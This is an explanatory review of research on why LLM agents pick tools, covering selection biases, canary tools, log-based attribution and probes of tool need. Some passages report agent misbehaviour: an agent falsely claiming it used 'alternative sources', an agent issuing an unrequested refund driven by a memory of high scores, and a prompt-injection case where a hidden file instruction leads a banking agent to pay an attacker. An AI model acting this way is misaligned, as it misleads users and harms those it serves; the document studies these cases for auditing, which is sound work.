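Suppose a model chooses between two tools, and the first position has a γ of 1. If the tools are otherwise identical, the model picks the second with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e), or 27%. If the second tool has a version with a β of 2, that probability rises to e² ÷ (e² + e), or 73%. The researchers started from the picks they observed and found the values of β and γ that best fitted them.

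Parameters had the largest and most consistent effects. Among the effects that were clearly different from zero, the median size of β was 3.82 for parameters and 1.48 for server names. If position made no difference, a β of 3.82 would make a tool about 46 times as likely to be picked as its rival, and a β of 1.48 would make it about four times as likely. Models generally preferred tools that listed their inputs as separate fields over tools that grouped them into one. Tool names rarely mattered, and when only the names differed, models often picked the first tool on the list.

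*BiasBusters* found that scrambling the parameter text alone had the least effect, but it scrambled the parameter descriptions of all five services at once, so no service gained an advantage over the others. Li and colleagues changed the names and structure of the parameters in only some tools. These differences may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

They also made a series of small changes to narrow down a reason. When they renamed the field `to` in an email tool as `recipient_id`, models picked that tool over an unchanged one in only 1% to 10% of trials. When they renamed it `receiver` instead, models picked the tool in 35% to 51% of trials. The word `receiver` never appeared in the requests, which is evidence against the explanation that models look for words that match the request. Another possible explanation is that `recipient_id` suggests a code number, whereas the requests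 gave email addresses. If so, explaining the field should make models pick the two tools about equally often. When both tools described the field in the same words, the unchanged tool's share fell from at least 90% to between 50% and 60%, which supports this explanation. Li and colleagues point out that they measured which tools the models selected, not how the models chose them.

The effect of a change can also depend on the other tools. A fuller description made Gemini 3.5 Flash more likely to choose an email tool when it was the only one of three tools with such a description (β = 3.50), but less likely when two of the three had one (β = −1.83). "It picked this tool because the description was fuller" could therefore be a good explanation with one tool list and a bad one with another.

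### When one of the tools is wrong

The bank's employee cares more about why the assistant picked a tool that could not answer the question than about its preferences between equivalent tools. Wang added praise to the description of a tool that could not do the job and tested whether two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, would pick it. When the tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever picked it, with or without the praise. When the tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, praise raised how often GPT-5.4-nano picked it from 16% to 51%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 0% to 21%. Wang separated these kinds of limit after seeing the data, so the split is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

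The numerical mistakes were most common when the request and the tools' limits used different units, or when the shortfall was small, such as a limit of 5 search results for a task that needed 15. For a 300 MB file, GPT-5.4-nano picked a tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit in half the trials even without praise, and in 80% with it. Wang notes that six kinds of task are too few to establish the cause. Moving the limits out of the prose into separate fields and removing the praise raised GPT-5.4-nano's rate of correct picks on numerical limits from 49% to 88%.

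Li and colleagues found a similar pattern. Adding an optional field for copying in another person made little difference to how often models chose an email tool, unless the request asked for a copy. Then all five models chose the tool with the field every time, even when it was listed second. Position and wording seem to matter most when the request does not clearly call for one tool. The bank's assistant may face such a request, because the employee asks about "exposure" while the database tool's description mentions "holdings by counterparty ID".

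*Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) gives agents wrong tools designed so that picking one points to a particular weakness. Each "canary" is a copy of a real tool with one kind of flaw, such as out-of-date information, a required access key that the agent doesn't have, or exaggerated claims about its power. In one run, GPT-4.1 had to convert five miles to kilometres and chose a converter advertised as research-grade over the ordinary one.

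Exaggerated claims were the only flaw that often led the six larger commercial models to call a canary. On average, these models called canaries with exaggerated claims in about 22% of the tasks that included one, compared with 9% for tools that concealed a need for authentication and under 3% for each of the other four flaws. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, called canaries with every kind of flaw, at rates between 11% and 26%.

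A call to a canary shows that its flaw did not stop the model from choosing it, but something else may have attracted the model to it. The choice also depends on the other tools in the list. When every task included all six kinds of canary, the rate at which GPT-4.1 chose the ones with exaggerated claims fell from 58% to 29%. A developer diagnosing a real agent should therefore plant canaries in the agent's actual tool list.

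### The tool before

The agent's earlier calls are also part of its input. Jia and Li (2026), in *AutoTool*, recorded 6,014 tool calls by an agent in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. They found that an observer who knows only how often the agent uses each tool has 3.50 bits of uncertainty about the next call, equivalent to about 11 equally likely options. Knowing the last call reduces this to 2.52 bits, or about six options, and knowing the last two reduces it to 1.93 bits, or about four. For example, the agent looked around after 88.7% of its moves to a new place.

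The pattern also appears outside the simulation. In almost 16,000 recorded runs from ToolBench, a collection of tasks using real online services, knowing the last tool left 3.62 bits of uncertainty about the next one, compared with 10.64 bits if all 1,595 tools were equally likely. That comparison overstates the influence of sequence, because some of the difference arises from certain tools being used more often than others.

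These figures show that the last call helps predict the next one, but not that it causes the next one. An agent that has just entered a room usually needs to look around, so the task itself could produce the pattern. To test whether the earlier call itself affects the next one, an experimenter would have to change or delete it in the agent's history while keeping the situation the same.

Jia and Li used the pattern to build a system that sometimes predicts the next action without running the language model. Its mistakes show the limits of such predictions. For example, agents in the recorded runs often opened a container after walking up to it, so the system mistakenly tried to open a sink.

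### How much a tool contributes to the answer

An experimenter can also remove whole tools and see how the answer changes. Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, turns such tests into a score for each tool using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the tools are the players. The Shapley value of tool i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

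The sum covers every set S of tools that leaves out tool i. Here n is the total number of tools, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the value of the answer when the agent has only the tools in S. The second bracket is the value that tool i adds to S. The first bracket weights each set so that the sum is the average value tool i adds across every possible order of adding the tools.

Suppose the quality of the bank assistant's answer is 0.2 with no tools, 0.8 with only the database, 0.5 with only web search and 0.9 with both. There are two possible orders:

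| Order | Database adds | Web search adds |
|---|---|---|
| Database first | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| Web search first | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The two scores add up to 0.7, the whole improvement from 0.2 to 0.9. An exact calculation needs a run for every possible set of tools, or 256 runs for eight tools. Horovicz instead removes each tool once and then tests a random sample of the other sets, which takes about 130 runs for eight tools.

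In tests with GPT-4o-mini, the tool a person would expect to matter, such as the calculator for arithmetic, scored 0.53 on average, compared with 0.07 for irrelevant tools. It had the highest score for six of seven requests. Removing the highest-scoring tool also changed the answer far more than removing the lowest-scoring one, but this is weak support for the method because the scores already depend on what happens when each tool is removed.

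Horovicz defines the value v(S) as the similarity in meaning between the answer with the tools in S and the answer with all the tools, whereas the bank example measures quality. When the assistant writes its paragraph about Norvane from news articles, removing web search would change that paragraph a great deal, so web search would get a high score even though it supplied the wrong figures.

Even with a perfect measure of quality, these scores would not explain why the agent chose a tool. The database would contribute 0.5 whether the assistant picked it for its description or because it came first in the list. A call that returns only an error message may contribute nothing to the answer, but something still caused the agent to make the call. The same formula could be used to explain the choice, but v would have to be the probability that the assistant calls web search, and the players would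 have to be parts of the prompt, such as a tool's description or a phrase in the request.

### What counts as the same choice

Most of these experiments compare how often agents pick each tool over many runs. The employee is asking about a single run in which the assistant searched the web, and wants to know what it would have done if something had been different.

One way to answer is to represent the model's random choice of each token as adding a random number to the model's score for every possible token and picking the highest total. The method infers which random numbers could have produced the token the model wrote, then reuses them in the changed situation. This carries over the randomness of the original run, but it also makes the model more likely to write the same token again, even if that token now means something different.

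*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with a text adventure. An agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the changed situation, it meets a lion, and option 2 is now to face the animal. Matching tokens raises the predicted probability of option 2, so the agent's cautious choice to hide from the bear counts as evidence that it would recklessly face the lion.

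Their alternative first labels each action by its meaning, such as "cautious" or "courageous". It then proceeds in three steps:

1. Infer the random factors that could have led to the observed meaning.
2. Use those factors to predict the meaning of the action in the changed situation.
3. Convert that prediction into probabilities for the actions available there, favouring those with the predicted meaning.

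The researchers tested this on short biographies written by GPT-2-XL, a small, old model whose internal states they altered so that it wrote about women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases when they matched tokens and in 4% when they matched meanings. Some of this improvement follows directly from the method, which used profession as the meaning to preserve. They did not test tool calls.

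Tool calls raise the same problem. If the bank's developer replaces `web_search` with a tool called `news_search`, the assistant may write a different name but still consult a public source. If the developer swaps only the names of the web and database tools, the assistant may write the same name as before but consult a different source. Whether either counts as a changed choice depends on the question. Someone asking why the assistant called a tool at all can treat every call as the same action. The employee wants to know why it used public sources rather than the bank's records, so the test should group tools by where their information comes from.

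## Which parts of the record led to an action?

When the bank's employee asks about the web search, the run is over and only its record remains. Several methods work backwards through such a record, from an action to the requests, memories and tool results that came before it. They score each part of the history by how much it contributed to the action, which researchers call attribution.

### What a log holds

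Engineers usually save a trajectory as a log, also called a trace. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 logs of failed runs, using software between the agents and their models to copy every request and reply. For each step, the logs hold the complete text the model received and its response. For each tool call, they typically hold the tool's name, arguments and output, and whether the call succeeded. The researchers also kept each system's prompts, tool list and code.

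Many logs contain much less. Who&When, an earlier collection of failed runs, includes only what the agents wrote. Chen, Wang and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its 184 cases, a developer could not reliably locate the fault from that text. They also had an automated investigator search their own logs for the step that caused each failure. It identified the right step in 30% of cases with the full logs, but in only 17% without the model's inputs and the general information about the system. At the bank, a log of outputs alone would show the call to `web_search` but not the description of `query_positions`, so a reader couldn't tell that the description doesn't mention exposure.

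The survey *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) adds an agent's plans and its use of stored memories to the list of things worth recording. Even a log with all of this usually omits the probabilities of the calls the model didn't make, so it shows that the assistant searched the web but not whether a database query was almost as likely.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of explaining what happened in a run. Feature attribution, a common method for simpler models, scores each part of an input by its influence on a single prediction. In trace-based diagnosis, a judge reads the whole log and looks for specific faults. The judge in this study was GPT-5, which marked whether the agent had broken any of six rules, such as choosing suitable tools or keeping track of the task's state.

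In 50 airline customer-service tasks, the judge found that the agent had lost track of the state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Unsuitable tool choices appeared in 26% of failed runs and 29% of successful ones. In 33 web research tasks, unsuitable tool choices appeared in 48% of failed runs and in none of the successful ones, but only two runs succeeded.

The paper concludes that feature attribution cannot reliably diagnose failures in agents' runs, but its experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict success from the judge's six marks, then used SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values, to find which marks most influenced that model's predictions. They did not apply SHAP to the agent's own choices, so the experiment doesn't show how well SHAP would explain those choices.

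The trace-based diagnosis depends on the judge's opinion. Its results are also correlations, so difficult tasks might cause an agent both to lose track and to fail. Marking a tool as unsuitable also doesn't explain why the agent chose it.

### Finding where a run went wrong

Most research on agents' logs concerns failure attribution, or finding the step responsible for a failed run. Researchers define that step differently. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, look for the earliest step that introduced the error. Chen, Wang and colleagues look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later part of the system was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it, they blame that part. Suppose a second agent at the bank reviews the credit memo and overlooks the figures about other lenders. The responsible step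 is the web search under the first definition and the review under the second.

The responsible step may also look less suspicious than the steps that follow it. In one run that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe, an agent makes a wrong click at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and spends later steps trying and failing to recover. A method that scores each step separately will tend to pick one of those recovery attempts instead of the wrong click.

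To correct for this, the method has an open-weight model read the log and scores each step by how weakly the model's hidden states match selected patterns found across many failed runs. It then raises the scores of earlier steps that suspicious later steps depend on, using the model's attention to estimate that dependence. With Qwen3.5-9B as the reader, the method picked the same step as human annotators in 23% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset.

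Annotators can disagree about which step was decisive, so *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests a diagnosis by acting on it. A model reads the log of a failed run, picks a step and proposes a different action there. The researchers restore the agent's simulated office to its exact state before that step, carry out the new action and let the agent continue five times. They also run it five times from its original action, because it might succeed on a second attempt anyway. The diagnosis's score is the difference between the two success rates, so if four of the five runs with the new action succeed and one of the five with the original action does, it scores 60 percentage points.

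Grok 4.7 had the highest average score of 13 recent models, 51.3 points across 62 failures, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Other systems use replay in similar ways. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose again at one step and measures how the outcomes shift, while *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step with corrected versions and runs the later steps again.

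A successful repair shows that a different action at the repaired step would have saved the run. Canale and Soulis point out that this need not be the step where the run first went wrong. The repair also doesn't explain why the agent acted as it did.

### Revealing the history piece by piece

Failure attribution doesn't help when a run seems to end well, because there is no apparent failure to trace. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, give the example of a customer who asks about a delayed parcel and receives a refund instead. There is no error message and the customer may be delighted, but the company has paid for a refund nobody requested. The agent has a stored memory of earlier refunds that earned high scores, which influences its choice more than the customer's question does.

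Their method is meant to find such influences behind any action, whether or not the run succeeded. It divides the history into components, each of which is one request, memory, piece of reasoning, tool call or tool result. It then shows the model the first component alone, the first two together, and so on. At each stage it records how probable the model finds the action that the agent eventually took. If a is that action and C₁, C₂ and so on are the components, the calculation is:

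ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

The first line gives the action's log probability after component i. The second gives the gain, or how much component i raised that log probability. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole tool call is the product of its tokens' probabilities and can be extremely small.

The following numbers for the refund are invented to illustrate the calculation:

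| Component added | Probability of the refund | ψ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role instructions | 0.01 | −4.61 | |
| Customer's question | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.69 |
| Tracking result showing a delay | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.69 |
| Memory of well-rated refunds | 0.60 | −0.51 | 2.71 |
| Agent's reasoning | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

The memory raises the probability of the refund the most, making it 15 times as likely. The agent's reasoning raises it much less, because the refund was already likely before the agent wrote that reasoning.

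The second stage looks for the sentences that matter within a high-scoring component. For each sentence s, the method calculates two quantities, using the history up to and including that component:

Drop(s) = log p(a | history) − log p(a | history without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | history)

The drop measures how much the action depends on the sentence, and the hold measures how well the sentence supports the action by itself. The sentence's score is the sum of the two. Suppose the memory contains the sentence "Customers gave refunds top marks". If removing it lowers the probability of the refund from 0.60 to 0.05, the drop is 2.48. If the sentence alone gives a probability of 0.30, the hold is −0.69, and the score is 1.79. Another sentence might be about the many parcels that were late that month. If removing it lowers the probability only to 0.55, and the sentence alone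 gives 0.006, its score is −4.52.

The probability given the full history cancels out when the two quantities are added. The score therefore compares the action's probability given only the sentence with its probability given everything else:

Drop(s) + Hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | history without s)

A sentence that matters only in combination with others can therefore get a low score. For example, "Refund any order marked R" may be decisive when the tracking result shows an R, but by itself it gives the model no reason to refund a particular order.

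The gains have a similar weakness because they depend on the order of the components. If a memory matters only once a later tool result arrives, the gain is assigned to the tool result. The first component, which in many agents contains the role instructions and tool descriptions, has no gain because there is nothing before it to compare it with. A developer who suspects that the description of `query_positions` led to the action would therefore have to edit it and run the agent again.

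### How well the scores match people's judgements

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight trajectories, all produced by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They designed seven of the cases and took the eighth from a public set of test questions. The refund example was an illustration and was not one of the eight.

In one of the eight cases, a user asked the agent to find a report and write a training manual based on it. The agent failed to find the report, claimed to have used "alternative sources" and wrote the manual anyway. The method gave the highest score to the user's request, which described the report's main findings. This is evidence that the agent's account of its sources was false. In another case, the agent had to identify a country from a library catalogue and wrongly answered Belarus. The highest-scoring component was an early list of search results that included an article labelled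 "BELARUSIAN", even though the agent later wrote that it still hadn't found the answer.

To check the sentence scores, five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only the sentences that all five marked. The method's top sentence was among these in 94% of the components tested, compared with 81% for removing one sentence at a time. This is weak evidence that the method finds actual causes, because there were few cases and the annotators were judging which sentences looked influential. If a model acted on a sentence that no reader would suspect, ranking that sentence first would lower the method's score.

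In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on about 1,350 trajectories, covering ordinary actions, harmful actions and refusals. For each trajectory, annotators working with a language model had marked one component as the main cause. The researchers compared Qian and colleagues' gains with a leave-one-out method, which removes one component from the full history and measures how much less probable the action becomes.

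The component with the largest gain was the marked cause in 37% of cases, while leave-one-out identified the marked cause in 54%. For ordinary actions, the largest gain was right more often, in 62% of cases compared with 37% for leave-one-out. For refusals, leave-one-out was right in 70% of cases and the largest gain in 15%. Leave-one-out may do worse on ordinary actions because later steps often repeat parts of the user's request, so removing the original has little effect.

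Both methods did worse when the marked cause was further from the action. For harmful actions, leave-one-out was right in 85% of cases when the cause came immediately before the action, but in 37% when other components came between them. This is a serious limitation for long tasks, where people most need help finding a cause.

### One action, several sources

Both of these studies look for the main influence on an action, but an action can have several sources. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that cancels a booking. An auditor asking which policy allowed the cancellation would find the answer in the agent's instructions, while one asking where the booking number came from would find it in the customer's message. A single ranking of the history by importance cannot answer both questions.

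They therefore make the auditor's question part of the task. Given a history, an action and a question, a method must find the source and the later steps that connect it to the action. Their benchmark, A³Bench, contains 1,396 questions of four kinds:

- which policy requirement governed the action
- where a value in the tool call came from
- how an earlier failure led to the action
- what led to an unsafe action.

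In one case of the last kind, a user asks a banking agent to read a file and update an address. The file contains a hidden instruction to send money to an attacker's account and mention the user's music subscription in the payment. The agent searches the user's past transactions, finds a payment of 50 for Spotify Premium and sends the same amount to the attacker. The annotated source of the transfer is the file, and the transaction search and its result are the connecting steps. If an auditor asked only why the amount was 50, the answer would be the transaction history.

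GPT-5.6 proposed the annotations, and two experienced reviewers checked them. In 17.6% of cases, at least one reviewer questioned the proposed source, usually because another source was also plausible, and the reviewers then agreed on an answer. Careful readers can therefore disagree about where an action came from even when they have the question and the full visible history.

### Small models as stand-ins

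Companies often use agents built on closed models, whose parameters and internal states outsiders cannot inspect. Liu and colleagues avoid the need for access by giving the record to small open-weight models that stand in for the closed one. These models have only two or three billion parameters each and exchange no information with the model that acted.

The method first uses the auditor's question to write an alternative to the action, which serves as the foil in a contrastive question. For example, if the auditor asks where a booking number came from, the alternative is to act without committing to that number. The stand-in reads the history and chooses between the actual action and the alternative, labelled A and B. The method then repeats the choice with the labels swapped and averages how strongly the stand-in favours the actual action across the two runs.

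It then calculates how sensitive this preference is to each token of the history, using gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an input changed slightly. It gives extra weight to tokens that are similar in meaning to the auditor's question:

weight of token i = sensitivity × exp(similarity to the question ÷ τ)

The constant τ controls how much the similarity matters. To score a whole step, the method adds up the weights of its tokens and divides by the square root of their number, so that long steps don't win just for being long. Three small stand-in models each rank the steps this way. If all three rank the same step first, the method accepts it as the source. Otherwise, a fourth small model chooses from the steps that appear in the top three of any of these rankings.

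On 1,041 test questions about actions taken by GPT-4.1, the method found the annotated source in 64.5% of cases (95% confidence interval 61.2% to 67.8%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the record and answered directly, was the best of the larger models at 60.4% (57.3% to 63.6%). The intervals overlap, and the method's overall lead is modest. GPT-4.1 found 57.1% of the sources on the same task, so having produced the actions gave it no obvious advantage in tracing them.

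The averages hide large differences between kinds of question:

| Question | Stand-ins | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy behind the action | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Origin of a value | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Effect of an earlier failure | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Cause of an unsafe action | 94.8% | 98.8% |

When the stand-ins got the origin of a value wrong, they usually picked a later step that repeated it. In one case, a shop's agent had to change a customer's address and found the ZIP code 77242 in an old order. It used the code to update another order before changing the account. The stand-ins picked that update as the source instead of the lookup that first returned the code. A simple search for the value's first appearance might do better on these questions, at least when the agent copied the value unchanged.

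Liu and colleagues also tested the earlier methods on each of the three stand-ins. Qian and colleagues' gains ranked the annotated source first in 0.1% to 26% of cases, and leave-one-out did so in 32% to 45%. The new method scored 38% to 57% with a single stand-in, although leave-one-out beat it on one of the three. These comparisons don't show that the earlier methods are poor at their original task, because here they had to work without the auditor's question and so gave the same ranking whatever the auditor wanted to know. They also measured the stand-ins' probabilities instead of those of the model that had acted.

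### Links in the record and causes in the model

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with annotations of the visible record. Liu and colleagues say that the links they recover are distinct from causes inside the model that acted. Suppose an airline's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a cancellation, and the agent asks for it. Annotators would mark the policy as the source of that request. But the agent may have learned in training to ask before cancelling anything, and would then have asked even without the policy. To find out, a developer would have to delete the policy and run the agent again.

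For a smaller set of actions taken by the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B, Liu and colleagues could trace the sources with the same model that had acted. Two models from IBM's Granite family were much less likely to choose the same actions as Qwen3.5-9B, yet they ranked the annotated sources higher than it did. Liu and colleagues take this as support for using other models as stand-ins for the one that acted. The result also suggests that scores on the benchmark depend more on reading the record well than on knowing how the acting model made its choice.

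A good reading of the record is still useful. Whatever happened inside the model, an auditor may need to know that a policy permitted an action, or that an account number came from the customer rather than a hidden instruction. But the reading largely leaves open the bank employee's question of why the assistant chose the web. The record shows that the words "Norvane Shipping" in the search came from the employee's request, but the same words could have gone into a database query, so their origin doesn't explain the choice.

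## Does the model register internally whether it needs outside help?

The record of a run shows whether an agent called a tool, but not whether the model internally distinguished requests it could handle alone from those it couldn't. When the agent chooses badly, the remedy depends on whether the model made that distinction. If it didn't, the developer has to supply it through training or a fixed rule. If it did, but the distinction didn't affect the tool call, the developer can try to use that internal information. Researchers look for such information with linear probes.

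### What a linear probe reads

A linear probe takes in a hidden state and gives out a probability. For the property "this model needs a tool for this request", the calculation is:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the hidden state, usually several thousand of them. The probe multiplies each by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant b. The function σ then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights were 1, 0.5 and 2, and b was −1. The total would be 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability would be 0.82.

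To train the probe, researchers run the model on requests whose labels they know and save the hidden states. They then adjust the probe's weights and b, leaving the model unchanged. The penalty for each request is −log p if the model needs a tool and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't, so the penalty in the example would be 0.20 in the first case and 1.70 in the second. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses the same formula for a different property, whether a call the model has just written is wrong.

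Researchers then test the probe on new requests. An AUROC of 0.9 means that, nine times in ten, the probe scores a request that needs a tool higher than one that doesn't.

A high probe score shows that the hidden state contains the information, but the model may not use it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), for example, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had to judge whether inferences were valid. It answered yes in all 1,200 trials, although the right answer was no in half of them. A probe on its hidden states classified 89.8% of the same trials correctly, with an AUROC of 0.964.

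### Needless calls

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* applies probes to the choice between answering directly and calling a tool. Its benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 simulated environments in which an agent has working tools but may not need them. A model might need help because a calculation is too large, it doesn't know a fact, or a procedure has too many steps to follow reliably. Easy tasks include naming the capital of France and predicting the output of `print(2+3)`, while hard ones include trillion-scale arithmetic and questions about invented places and events, which no model could have learned about in training.

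The six models tested called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use fewer tools reduced useful calls along with useless ones. When the prompt told Qwen3-14B that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly, its calls on 2,250 test tasks fell from 2,211 to 1,020, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.3%.

Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped the Qwen models somewhat but failed badly with the two Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B wrote that it would call a tool but almost never produced a valid call, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

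To find out whether the models lacked the necessary information, the researchers had each one answer every task once without tools. If it failed, they labelled the task as needing a tool for that model. They trained a probe on 900 labelled tasks, using the hidden states from all layers at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On the test tasks, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for all six models, including the Llama models that had stopped making valid calls.

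They then used the probe to choose the opening sentence of the model's reply. If the probe's score was below a threshold, the reply began "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it began "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then continued the reply and could still do the opposite of what the opening sentence said. On average, this method cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The best prompt with comparable accuracy cut calls by only 4.2%. With the opening sentence, Qwen3-14B made 1,227 calls and got 92.4% of the tasks right.

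Individual models varied widely around this average. Llama-3.1-8B lost almost 10 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.3-70B gained about 5. Both often did not follow the inserted sentence. The method also makes an agent's log harder to interpret, because "I need to use a tool for this question" looks like the model's own reason for a call even though other software put it there.

### One unaided attempt or ten

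Cheng and colleagues use a stricter standard of need, counting a tool as unnecessary only if the model answered the question correctly in all ten attempts without tools. They tested each model on 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They then gave the models a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether each model called it.

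The calls did not match the need in 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions, depending on the model:

| Model | Arithmetic: needed, not called | Arithmetic: called, not needed | Factual: needed, not called | Factual: called, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 17.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 18.7% | 23.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 15.9% | 14.9% |
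| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 20.1% | 12.7% |

A general tendency to call tools too often or too rarely doesn't explain these errors. Qwen3-8B called the calculator too often but searched too rarely. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator on 25% of the problems where it needed it and 31% of those where it didn't.

The two ways of labelling need can give different results for the same question. If a model gets a question right nine times in ten, it will usually be labelled as not needing a tool when judged on a single attempt. If it must get ten out of ten attempts right, it will usually be labelled as needing one, because its chance of doing so is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰). When Cheng and colleagues increased the number of attempts from five to fifteen, the average share of arithmetic problems that needed a tool rose from 26.2% to 34.7%. A bank that cannot tolerate an occasional wrong figure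 would want the stricter label, while a company trying to save on search fees might prefer the looser one.

With the stricter labels, the probes worked well on arithmetic but less well on factual questions. Cheng and colleagues scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. For Llama-3.1-70B, the probes scored at least 0.4 at 86% of the tested combinations of layer and token position on arithmetic, and at 40% on factual questions.

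Their explanation is that the text of an arithmetic problem shows how hard it is, because harder problems have longer numbers or more steps. The wording of a factual question gives little indication of whether a particular model has learned the answer. The hard factual tasks in When2Tool avoid this problem because they are about invented things, so a probe may only need to detect that a name is unfamiliar. TruthfulQA's questions are about the real world, and a model that has learned a popular misconception may show no sign of uncertainty.

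When2Tool itself reports a similar drop on ordinary questions. New probes trained for Qwen3-4B on six public sets of factual questions had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.84, compared with 0.95 on the benchmark. The high scores on the benchmark therefore depend partly on how clearly its tasks divide into easy and hard.

### From need to call

Cheng and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model would call a tool, and these worked well on both kinds of question. A probe's weights form a direction in the space of hidden states, so the researchers could compare the direction for "needs a tool" with the direction for "will call a tool" by taking the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

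The two directions were partly aligned on arithmetic in some middle layers of the Qwen models. They were almost perpendicular in the late layers at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the first token of its reply. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between them was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions.

The researchers then compared the true need for a tool, the probe's reading of that need and the model's action on individual questions for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In most mismatches, the probe's reading was correct and the model acted against it. Many of these readings were close to 0 or 1, so the errors were not confined to borderline cases. Cheng and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap", in which the model recognises that it needs a tool but does not act accordingly.

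Cheng and colleagues have weaker evidence for "knowing" than for the mismatch. They trained the probe to match the true labels, so a good probe will agree with those labels whether or not the model can use the same information. Any remaining error then appears to arise between recognition and action. Qwen3-0.6B's yes answers show that what a probe reads can be far removed from what affects the output. Cheng and colleagues changed the models' calls by steering along the "will call" direction, but they did not steer along the "needs a tool" direction, and they describe their evidence about the second direction as correlational.

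The angle between two probes is also hard to interpret. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the direction that best detects a property with the one that best changes the model's behaviour, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The two directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property. A good probe gives little weight to numbers that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, even if those numbers also carry information about the property. Its direction can therefore differ from the average difference between the two classes, which worked better for steering. So two probes could be perpendicular even though the model's representations of the two properties overlap.

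The information is still useful. Cheng and colleagues used the "needs a tool" probe to force a call when it predicted the model needed one and block a call when it didn't. On new questions, this reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatches on arithmetic from 41.6% to 9.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B's on factual questions from 28.7% to 15.9%.

Asking the models whether a tool was necessary, yes or no, was much less informative. Llama-3.1-8B said no for every factual question. Asking also changed what the models did next. Qwen3-8B reversed its decision about the calculator on 49% of the arithmetic problems once it was asked. It then acted on its stated answer in 98% of cases, so someone who saw only those runs would think that its self-assessment had always guided its calls.

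### Self-knowledge or difficulty

A probe that predicts whether a model needs help may be detecting something about that model, such as a failure to recall a fact, or it may be detecting that the question is hard for almost any model. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that if a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can predict many of its errors just by detecting the subject. It can also use the question's format, since a guess is more likely to be right when there are only two options. They argue that such shortcuts have inflated earlier reports of self-awareness in language models.

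To test whether the probe for need was mainly detecting difficulty, When2Tool trained another probe only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. With a similar number of tool calls, the probe for need gave 84.8% accuracy and the probe for difficulty gave 82.2%. The small gap suggests that most of the benefit could come from detecting difficulty, and When2Tool says it has not ruled out surface cues.

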